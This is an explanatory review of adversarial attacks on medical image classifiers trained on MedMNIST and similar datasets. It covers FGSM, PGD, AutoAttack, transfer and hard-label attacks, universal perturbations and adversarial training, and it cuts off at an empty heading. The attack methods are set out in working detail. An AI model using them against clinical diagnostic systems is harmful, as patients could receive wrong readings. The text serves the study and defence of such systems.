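# Adversarial robustness of medical image classifiers on MedMNIST and other small benchmarks, and what clinical use adds

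## MedMNIST, small perturbations and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make an image classifier, a network that assigns pictures to categories, misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on a different part of the data. If the picture is a skin lesion or a retinal scan, such an error may affect what treatment a patient receives. Researchers have proposed many defences and tested a good number of them on small public collections of medical images such as MedMNIST.

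### The MedMNIST collection

MedMNIST, named after the older MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a set of biomedical image datasets, most of them already public, converted to a single format. The first release held ten datasets of 28×28-pixel images. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes an enlarged version with twelve two-dimensional datasets (708,069 images) and six three-dimensional ones (9,998 images). The January 2024 release (MedMNIST, 2024) adds versions of the two-dimensional images at 64×64, 128×128 and 224×224 pixels.

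Yang and colleagues built MedMNIST mainly to compare learning algorithms, but also for teaching. In an earlier benchmark, the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, the winning teams reported that tuning, image preparation and combining several models could matter more than the learning method, which made the method's contribution hard to isolate. Yang and colleagues therefore fixed the image format and the split into training, validation and test images, so that users need no medical background.

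Yang and colleagues state that MedMNIST is "NOT intended for clinical use", because shrinking medical images so much might remove what distinguishes one disease from another. The 2024 release repeats the warning, although it offers larger images. To make the 28×28 version of RetinaMNIST, Yang and colleagues crop each photograph of the back of the eye to a square 1,736 pixels wide and then shrink it, so each pixel of the result stands for a patch of 62×62 original pixels.

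The table lists the published sizes of ten of the two-dimensional datasets. Its last column gives the accuracy that the datasets' makers measured for ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on unaltered 28×28 test images.

| Dataset | Image type | Classes | Training / validation / test | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | Skin lesions under a dermatoscope, colour | 7 | 7,007 / 1,003 / 2,005 | 73.5% |
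| RetinaMNIST | Retinal photographs, colour | 5 | 1,080 / 120 / 400 | 52.4% |
| OCTMNIST | Retinal optical coherence tomography, grey | 4 | 97,477 / 10,832 / 1,000 | 74.3% |
| OrganAMNIST | Abdominal CT, axial slices, grey | 11 | 34,581 / 6,491 / 17,778 | 93.5% |
| OrganCMNIST | Abdominal CT, coronal slices, grey | 11 | 13,000 / 2,392 / 8,268 | 90.0% |
| OrganSMNIST | Abdominal CT, sagittal slices, grey | 11 | 13,940 / 2,452 / 8,829 | 78.2% |
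| PathMNIST | Colorectal tissue slides, colour | 9 | 89,996 / 10,004 / 7,180 | 90.7% |
| TissueMNIST | Kidney cells under a microscope, grey | 8 | 165,466 / 23,640 / 47,280 | 67.6% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Children's chest X-rays, grey | 2 | 4,708 / 524 / 624 | 85.4% |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound, grey | 2 | 546 / 78 / 156 | 86.3% |

Some of the tasks differ from what their names suggest. In the organ datasets, the classifier identifies which of eleven organs a slice shows and makes no diagnosis. The five RetinaMNIST classes are ordered grades of diabetic eye disease. BreastMNIST combines normal and benign scans into one class, labelled "positive", and puts malignant scans in the other, which reverses ordinary medical usage. PathMNIST's test images come from a different clinical centre than its training images, so it tests to a small extent whether a classifier generalises beyond one laboratory's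 slides.

The organ datasets have since shrunk slightly because their makers removed some blank images. The documentation of kosmos, a software library that loads the data, lists 34,561 training images for OrganAMNIST, 20 fewer than in the table.

### Perturbations and their size

An image is a list x of d numbers, with one number per pixel if it is grey and three if it is colour. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A classifier f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores also yield a probability for each class.

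A loss L measures how wrong the model is on an image whose true class is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 for the true class gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

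Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, write the worst such adjustment as

δ* = the δ that maximises L(y, f(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the adversarial perturbation, a list of d small changes that the attacker adds to the image, and ε is the perturbation budget. Practical attacks use the loss gradient to search for δ* and find only an approximation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a defence from the same expression by choosing the weights that minimise this worst-case loss on average.

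An attacker may try to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the resulting inputs untargeted and targeted adversarial examples. The difference matters in medicine, where classifying a melanoma as a harmless mole is a worse error than the reverse.

The symbol ‖δ‖∞ is the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single number in the list. The other common measure is the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line length of the whole list of changes:

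‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

Digital images often store 8 bits per value, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the brightness range (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). An l-infinity budget of 4/255 lets the attacker move every value in the image up or down by up to four of these steps, about 1.6% of the range.

Suppose that all d of them move by exactly ε. Each term under the square root is then ε², the sum is dε², and the l2 length of the perturbation is

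‖δ‖₂ = ε√d

A 28×28 colour image has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 values, so at ε = 4/255 the maximum L2 length of a perturbation is 0.76. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the maximum length is 6.09. For grey images at these sizes, the maximum lengths are 0.44 and 3.51. With the same ε, the maximum length grows eightfold because the side of the image does.

Higher image resolution can help an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues show that in a linear model, many tiny input changes, each with the same sign as its weight, add up to a shift in the output. This shift is proportional to the number of inputs if the average size of the weights stays the same. A result at 28×28 pixels therefore may not hold at 224×224 under the same ε.

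By contrast, a fixed l2 budget spread evenly over an image allows less change per value as the image gets larger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers for everyday photographs, uses an l2 budget of 0.5 for 32×32 images. Spread evenly, that budget allows a change of 2.6/255 per value in a 28×28 colour image, but only a third of one brightness step in a 224×224 colour image. An attacker can also use the whole budget to change a single value by half the brightness range, which an l-infinity budget of 4/255 forbids.

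Scores under the two norms are thus not interchangeable. However, a model that withstands all changes with an l2 length of up to ε√d also withstands any l-infinity attack with budget ε, because no perturbation within that budget has a greater l2 length. For a 224×224 colour image and ε = 4/255, that length is 6.09.

Neither norm measures what a person notices. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that changing one corner pixel by ε and changing the whole image by ε have the same l-infinity size but look different. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. For photographs, Croce and colleagues use 8/255 on 32×32 images and 4/255 on ImageNet, a large set of higher-resolution images. Mouton and colleagues carry the 4/255 budget over to MedMNIST at 32×32 pixels and assume that a radiologist would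 see no change. That is plausible for an organ in a CT slice, but less certain for a diagnosis that depends on faint texture.

### Clean, robust and balanced accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is one of the permitted perturbations.

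Researchers cannot simply compute robust accuracy for a large network. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no fast general method is known. Instead, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If a weak attack leaves the model wrong on 10 of 100 images, its measured robust accuracy is 90%, but a stronger attack might have left it wrong on 60. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on the true figure. Certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change within the budget alters a prediction, give a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

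Some papers instead report an attack success rate, commonly as a share of the images that the model originally classified correctly. If clean accuracy is 80% and the attack succeeds on 25% of those images, robust accuracy is 60%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across attackers with different powers or aims, and robust accuracies need the same care.

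Both measures count images, so a common class can dominate them. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy within each class. In DermaMNIST, 1,341 of the 2,005 test images are ordinary moles (melanocytic nevi), so a program that always outputs "nevus" has a clean accuracy of 67%. Its balanced accuracy is only 14%, because it gets one of the seven classes entirely right and the other six entirely wrong.

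A trained network can have a milder, less obvious form of the same fault. In *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*, Shehu, Flomo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that reached 74% accuracy on DermaMNIST. Under the standard decision rule, it recognised only 31% of the melanomas, and its balanced accuracy was 42.5%.

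No perturbation changes the output of the program that always answers "nevus", so its robust accuracy is also 67% at every ε. A defence that pushes a model toward the common class can therefore raise robust accuracy on DermaMNIST while making the model useless for finding cancer. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy under attack, which makes this failure visible.

Some work on the same datasets uses "robustness" in another, unrelated sense. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025), it means a model's tolerance of wrong labels in its training data, so the paper's scores don't measure performance on perturbed images.

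### What the attacker knows

A threat model is the set of assumptions about the attacker under which a defence is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The target class is part of the goals, and the norm and ε are part of the capabilities.

A white-box attacker has the model and its weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has only the outputs, perhaps for a limited number of queries, or works from a substitute model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access, which falls between the two, and "no-box", where the attacker has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

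Most evaluations assume the white-box case, in which the attacker knows the model's weights, even though hospitals do not publish their software's weights. Carlini and colleagues defend this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when everything about its design is public. Secrets are acceptable only if the defender can replace them easily and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A model that is truly robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold.

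A fair test requires an adaptive attack as well as full access. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Carlini and colleagues regard this as the most important part of any evaluation, because existing attacks were tuned against older defences and may fail on a new one even if it is not robust. The standard example is gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradients that the attack follows, but perturbations within the budget can still fool the classifier. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one black-box attack, as a common minimum and invite adaptive attacks on top of it.

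### Robust accuracy and safety

A patient is harmed by a wrong reading, whatever caused it. When, then, does a higher robust accuracy mean a safer classifier?

Carlini and colleagues argue that searching for worst-case failures is useful even where nobody attacks. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. They concede that small l-infinity or l2 changes poorly represent real threats. They argue that a model that fails against such changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, though a model that passes may still fail there.

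In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) doubt that the worst case represents clinical use. They measure the probability that a model keeps the right answer when the disturbance is random rather than chosen by an attacker. Their ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68% on PathMNIST but scored 40.20% under motion blur.

How often attacks happen also matters, because defended models tend to lose some clean accuracy. Let q be the share of images that an attacker has altered, a the clean accuracy that a defence costs, and r the robust accuracy that it adds. If all errors are equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

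q > a / (a + r)

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean images by 5 points and raises it on attacked images by 60 points improves overall accuracy only if more than 7.7% of images are attacked. If attacks are rarer than that, the defence needs another justification, such as better readings of blurred and noisy images or fewer of the most harmful errors.

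## How attacks are computed and why undefended classifiers fail

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train a network, computes how the loss changes with each weight. It can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel, so an attacker who has the weights can find a damaging perturbation with ordinary training software. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson and Kohane, 2018) reports successful white-box and black-box attacks in three clinical fields.

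### FGSM: one step

The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL, is a list with one number for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, uses only the signs of these numbers:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(y, f(x)))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true class y and propagates it back to the pixels. The attacker then adds ε to values with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from values with a negative gradient. Finally, the attacker clips all values to between 0 and 1 so that the result is still a valid image.

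An attack can discard the size of the gradient because an l-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so changing an unimportant pixel doesn't reduce how far the important ones can move. Under the gradient's linear approximation, the strongest attack moves every pixel to its limit.

A linear classifier shows how much this achieves. Suppose that it gives a 28×28 grey chest X-ray the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + b

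and reports pneumonia when s is positive. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. To lower the score, the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens the others. At ε = 4/255, each pixel lowers the score by 0.05 × 4/255, which is only 0.0008, but all 784 contributions point the same way:

784 × 0.05 × 4/255 = 0.615

An X-ray with a score of 0.5 drops to −0.115, and the pneumonia disappears from the report.

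Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down by 4/255. About half the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√784 × 0.05 × 4/255 = 0.022

The attack moves the score 28 times as far as typical noise does, because 784/√784 = √784 = 28. The two perturbations have the same l-infinity size and l2 length, and differ only in whether their signs match the weights. To flip the X-ray with a score of 0.5, the noise would have to land 23 standard deviations from its average, which will never happen in practice.

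For a square grey image whose weights are all equal in size, this factor is the side length in pixels, which is 28 for the original MedMNIST images and 224 for the largest versions.

### PGD: many small steps

A deep network is not linear, and its gradient is accurate only close to the image where the attacker computed it. One large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

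x⁰ = x + random noise between −ε and ε

xᵗ = Π_ε( xᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇ₓL(y, f(xᵗ⁻¹))) )

Here α is the step size, usually smaller than ε, and Π_ε is the projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel that began at 0.500 must stay between 0.484 and 0.516. The random start lets the attacker rerun the attack from different points near the same image. An older variant, the basic iterative method, starts from the unaltered image.

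Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) ran both FGSM and PGD on the same models in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. A 20-layer network for retinal OCT scans had a clean accuracy of 95.0%. FGSM with a budget of 2/255 reduced it to 63.0%, and 20 steps of PGD with the same budget reduced it to 35.2%. Testing this network with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 27.8 points.

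### AutoAttack's four parts

PGD can also overstate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace this to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The result depends heavily on the step size, and the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a 1,000-step attack may be hardly stronger than a much shorter one.

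The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient. Let zᵢ be the score for class i and pᵢ its probability. Then

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ (summed over the wrong classes i)

When the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0. Both terms are then so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 has this effect without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein showed this problem in a published defence for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores by a constant.

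AutoAttack combines four attacks that fail for different reasons:

| Part | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD on cross-entropy for 100 steps, with a step size that adapts | Errors that PGD misses because its step size is wrong |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Errors hidden by overconfident probabilities |
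| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes | Errors close to the image that the loss-maximising attacks miss |
| Square Attack | Tries random square patches and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Errors behind masked gradients, since it uses none |

Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps search the full range of allowed perturbations, and the smaller later steps refine the result.

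The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss divides one gap between scores by another:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong score) / (the highest score − the third highest)

Multiplying all scores by 1,000 doesn't change the DLR loss, because the factor cancels. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under a well-tuned version of PGD on cross-entropy, 54.0% under APGD on the same loss, and 48.5% under APGD on the DLR loss. Replacing the loss therefore lowered accuracy much more than adapting the step size did.

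Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10%. Undefended MedMNIST classifiers keep almost no accuracy under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack's standard settings do not fit every medical dataset. The targeted DLR loss uses the third and fourth highest scores, so it needs at least four classes, but PneumoniaMNIST and BreastMNIST have only two. The standard nine target classes also exceed the number of incorrect classes available in DermaMNIST (six), RetinaMNIST (four) and OCTMNIST (three). An "AutoAttack" result on these datasets is hard to compare with others unless the paper explains its changes to the settings.

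### Attacks without the weights

In a transfer attack, an outsider who cannot obtain a hospital's model trains a substitute for the same task, computes perturbations on it and submits the altered images to the real system. The attack works to the extent that the two models draw similar boundaries between classes. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, consider black-box attacks the most realistic scenario for medical systems. They tested transfer on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides.

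Earlier medical studies had trained the substitute and the target on the same images. When Bortsova and colleagues gave the two models different training data, the attacks were considerably less effective, and using different architectures weakened them further. Public benchmarks with fixed training sets are therefore close to ideal for the attacker, so transfer rates measured on MedMNIST may overstate what an outsider could do to a system trained on private scans.

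Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) tested how well attacks transfer between models in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They used PathMNIST, DermaMNIST, RetinaMNIST and the chest X-ray collection CheXpert, all at 224×224 pixels. The models were four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. With seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, this made 3,500 combinations. The average success rate was 91–93% between different transformers and 72–82% between different convolutional networks.

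These figures are probably weak evidence about transfer. All seven models were pretrained on everyday photographs, and Curl and colleagues did not train them further on the medical labels. They counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified the altered image, so a model that guesses evenly among PathMNIST's nine classes would show an 89% success rate even if the images were unaltered.

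A sixteenfold increase in ε should make an attack far stronger, yet the success rate of attacks transferred between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and perturbation size measure different aspects of an attack. A simpler explanation is that the models had already misclassified most of the images. The error rate on unaltered images would show whether they had.

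An attacker can query the real system instead of building a substitute. If the system returns confidence scores, trial and error may be enough. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, changed a single pixel in skin, OCT and chest images. Their program kept 100 candidate changes, combined them at random and retained those that most reduced confidence in the true class, for up to 100 rounds. They report that this could turn most of the images into adversarial examples. Such an attack can use up to about 10,000 queries per image and may change the pixel by far more than 4/255.

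When a system returns only a label, the attacker can choose a direction d, a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per pixel value, and add r·d to the image. A binary search finds the smallest r at which the label changes. If that r is within ε, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the attacker looks for a direction that needs a smaller r. A method called RayS begins with all +1s, flips the signs of one half of the image at a time and keeps a flip if the required r falls. It then repeats this with quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

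Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that this search gradually approximates the gradient signs that FGSM would use. The search does not have to find all of them. In the linear example, an attacker who gets only 60% of the signs right still moves the score by 0.12, more than five times the effect of typical noise.

Liu and colleagues improve the search by deriving the starting signs from the image's mix of coarse and fine detail, and by dividing the image where those signs change instead of at fixed midpoints. On ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) and at most 50 queries, their attack caused a standard 50-layer network to misclassify 55.0% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, the best earlier method. With 3,000 queries, both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of images.

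The paper's only medical test used PathMNIST at 28×28 pixels. Within 50 queries, the new attack succeeded on 35.0% of images and ADBA on 21.0%. The results table does not restate ε. The target was a multilayer perceptron, a simple network without the convolutional layers usual in image classifiers. A few dozen labels can therefore be enough to fool a medical classifier, but the success rates may not carry over to the networks that most MedMNIST studies use.

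### One pattern for all images

The attacks described so far require a new computation for every image. A universal perturbation is a pattern that an attacker computes once and can add to any image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) computed such patterns for skin lesion images, retinal OCT scans and chest X-rays in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*.

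They fine-tuned seven ImageNet-pretrained architectures on the medical images, resized to 299×299 pixels. To build a pattern, they started with a blank one and went through the training images in random order. For each image, they computed a small FGSM step and added it to the pattern, keeping the total within the budget. They then applied the finished pattern to test images that weren't used to make it. As a control, they used random patterns of the same size.

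The table shows results for one architecture, Inception V3, under an l-infinity budget. Hirano and colleagues set the budget as a percentage of the images' average maximum brightness, which roughly equals the values shown.

| Task | Test images | Clean accuracy | Budget | Predictions changed by the pattern | Predictions changed by a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 3,015 | 87.7% | 9/255 | 90.0% | 11.8% |
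| Retinal OCT, 4 classes | 3,360 | 95.5% | 15/255 | 73.9% | 3.4% |
| Chest X-ray, 2 classes | 540 | 97.6% | 10/255 | 79.8% | 3.0% |

The gap between the last two columns shows that real networks behave like the linear example, with nearly all the damage coming from the perturbation's alignment and little from its size alone. The budgets are two to four times the 4/255 common in MedMNIST work, although Hirano and colleagues describe the patterns as almost imperceptible.

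The OCT result is close to total failure, even though its figure looks the mildest. The test set has equal numbers of all four classes, so giving every scan the same label would change about 75% of predictions. The pattern nearly did this, moving most scans into a single class. On chest X-rays, giving every image the same label would change only about half the predictions, but the pattern changed 79.8%, so it reversed most of the diagnoses.

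Hirano and colleagues also built patterns that push every image toward a chosen label, this time limiting the pattern's l2 norm. One made Inception V3 label 94.4% of skin images as melanoma, compared with 12.2% for a random pattern. Another made it label 96.1% of chest X-rays as normal, although half the X-rays showed pneumonia.

These patterns work on many different images but don't transfer reliably between models. Patterns computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of other architectures' predictions on skin images, 10% on chest X-rays and 2% on OCT scans. Targeted patterns had almost no effect on other architectures. To use this method well, an attacker would need the hospital's model or a substitute with the same architecture.

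### Why medical classifiers break so easily

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) found in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that attacks on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images needed smaller perturbations than attacks on everyday photographs. The linear example does not explain why medical classifiers would be more vulnerable, because it applies to any classifier with many inputs.

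Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why medical image classifiers are vulnerable to attack. Medical images are full of fine biological texture, which creates more regions where a small change has a large effect on the loss. More importantly, in their view, networks designed for huge photograph collections have far more capacity than a medical task needs, which makes the loss surface "sharp", meaning that it rises steeply around each image.

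Sharpness by itself explains little, because a loss that rises steeply when the pixels change slightly is almost a definition of vulnerability. The useful part of the claim is that excess capacity causes the sharpness, which Rodriguez and colleagues tested directly.

Five networks trained on chest, skin and OCT images at 224×224 pixels all reached a clean accuracy of 95–97%. Each was trained ten times with different splits of the data. The table shows the average accuracy that remained under 20-step PGD. The paper gives the budgets as 1, 0.1 and 2, apparently in brightness steps of 1/255.

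| Network | Chest X-ray, ε = 1/255 | Skin, ε = 0.1/255 | OCT, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT (5 convolutional layers) | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, and they advise clinics without security expertise to choose the smallest model that performs adequately. The gap in robustness on chest X-rays is very large even though all five networks saw the same textures, which suggests that texture alone doesn't explain why classifiers are vulnerable.

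It is much less certain that the gap is due to size. Depth or design may matter more than the number of weights. Among the ResNets, going from 20 to 50 layers made no consistent difference on skin or OCT images. The big jump is between the ResNets and CBR-LargeT, which also has larger filters, more frequent pooling and no skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers). The layer sizes that Rodriguez and colleagues describe imply that CBR-LargeT has about 8.5 million weights, whereas the usual 20-layer ResNet for small images has about 0.27 million. If they used that version, the most robust network had about thirty times as many weights as one of the fragile ones.

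The choice of budgets also makes the result look stronger, because Rodriguez and colleagues tabulated the ε that gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks. For skin images this was a tenth of a brightness step, so saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation. They did not run AutoAttack, so gradient masking might account for part of CBR-LargeT's advantage. On chest X-rays, 20 steps of PGD lowered its accuracy by only half a point more than the single step of FGSM did. That could mean the network is robust at a small budget, or that its gradients don't help PGD find a stronger attack.

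Rodriguez and colleagues also offer saliency maps as evidence, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. CBR-LargeT's maps centre on the diseased area, while ResNet-50's spread over irrelevant regions. This fits the idea that the deeper network relies more on nonrobust features, patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. However, a handful of example images is too few to establish how common this difference is.

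Neither Hirano and colleagues nor Rodriguez and colleagues ran a comparable test of texture. Such a test would keep the network and the diagnostic task fixed and vary only the fine detail. An attacker need not adapt to the texture of each image, however, since the same universal pattern works on thousands of them.

Shared pretraining may help explain why transfer attacks succeed. Medical developers often start from weights learned on ImageNet because they have few images of their own. Bortsova and colleagues suspected that two models pretrained this way would keep similar features and therefore have similar weaknesses. They compared pairs of pretrained models with pairs trained from random weights. They found that pretraining could greatly increase transfer, even between different architectures, and that the increase was larger where pretraining had improved performance more.

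Later work supports a link between this vulnerability and ImageNet pretraining. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that attackers can compute universal patterns from everyday photographs alone and use them to fool medical classifiers that started from ImageNet weights. Keeping training data private therefore gives less protection than one might expect if the starting weights are public.

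But networks can be fragile without pretraining, and shared pretraining does not guarantee that attacks transfer between them. Rodriguez and colleagues trained all their networks from random weights, and two of the ResNets still fell below 1% accuracy on chest X-rays at a perturbation size of 1/255. Hirano and colleagues started all seven of their architectures from ImageNet weights and trained them on the same medical images, yet their universal patterns hardly transferred on OCT scans. The 2026 transfer study by Curl and colleagues cannot settle the role of pretraining because it includes no randomly initialised models for comparison.

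## Adversarial training on skin, retinal and organ images

Adversarial training runs an attack during training so that the network learns from perturbed images paired with their correct labels. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, call it the most effective defence. It often raises robust accuracy from near zero to between 20% and 50%. On some medical datasets, however, a classifier could score as high by always predicting the most common class.

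### One training step

To the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ, adversarial training adds an outer search over the weights, written θ:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(y, f_θ(x + δ)) ]

The average runs over the training images, and PGD stands in for the inner maximum. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image, often for ten steps, against the current weights.
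3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, and discard the perturbed images.

The perturbed images are of no further use because the weights have changed, and the worst perturbation has changed with them.

The linear X-ray classifier from the previous section shows what this does to a model. Suppose that pixel i is on average μᵢ brighter than the midpoint in pneumonia images and μᵢ darker in healthy ones. On clean images, its weight wᵢ adds wᵢμᵢ to the average score of a pneumonia image. The attacker can take away ε|wᵢ|, so under attack the pixel contributes at most

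|wᵢ| (|μᵢ| − ε)

If |μᵢ| is smaller than ε, this is negative for any nonzero weight, so training pushes the weight toward zero. Such a pixel is a nonrobust feature. Hundreds of them together may predict pneumonia well, so a model that drops them usually loses some clean accuracy.

### TRADES and MART

Plain adversarial training uses only the perturbed images. TRADES, a variant from 2019, trains on the clean image and separately penalises any movement in the prediction:

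L_TRADES = CE(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy, and p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two lists are identical and increases as they differ more. KL does not use the true label.

The number β sets the price of instability. Consider two networks looking at the same melanoma in a two-class task:

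| | Probability of melanoma, clean | Probability of melanoma, attacked | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Network B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The more confident network A has the lower training loss at β = 1, but at β = 6, a common setting, network B does, because its predictions change less under attack even though it is less confident on the clean image. If β is too large for the task, it becomes hard to get a lower loss than a network that outputs the same probabilities for every image, because that network's KL term is exactly zero.

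Something like this seems to have happened on PathMNIST. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of convolutional network with TRADES, three times each. Two of the four scored 18.64% (1,338 of the 7,180 test images) in every run, on clean images and under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. When another method gave the same figure, Teymourian and colleagues attributed it to a network that gives every image one label. A third network averaged 57.0% on clean images with a standard deviation of 27.1 points, which is what one collapsed run out of three would produce.

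MART, from 2020, weights the stability penalty by how badly the network does on the clean image. The reasoning is that an adversarial example is by definition an altered version of an image that the network got right, so images that it already gets wrong need separate treatment. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, adapted the idea to medical networks with this loss:

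L = CE(x + δ, y) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) · (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image, and λ sets the weight of the stability penalty, as β did. The cross-entropy is now computed on the perturbed image. The full MART loss also penalises a high probability for the most probable wrong class. The stability penalty is multiplied by 0.1 for an image whose true class gets a probability of 0.9, and by 0.8 for one whose true class gets 0.2.

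MART gives extra weight to badly classified images, many of which belong to rare diseases in an unbalanced dataset. It may suit medicine less well than it seems to, because the extra weight applies to the loss term that keeps the prediction steady, and that term is also low when the prediction is steadily wrong. Only the cross-entropy term trains the network toward the right diagnosis.

### Messidor and ISIC

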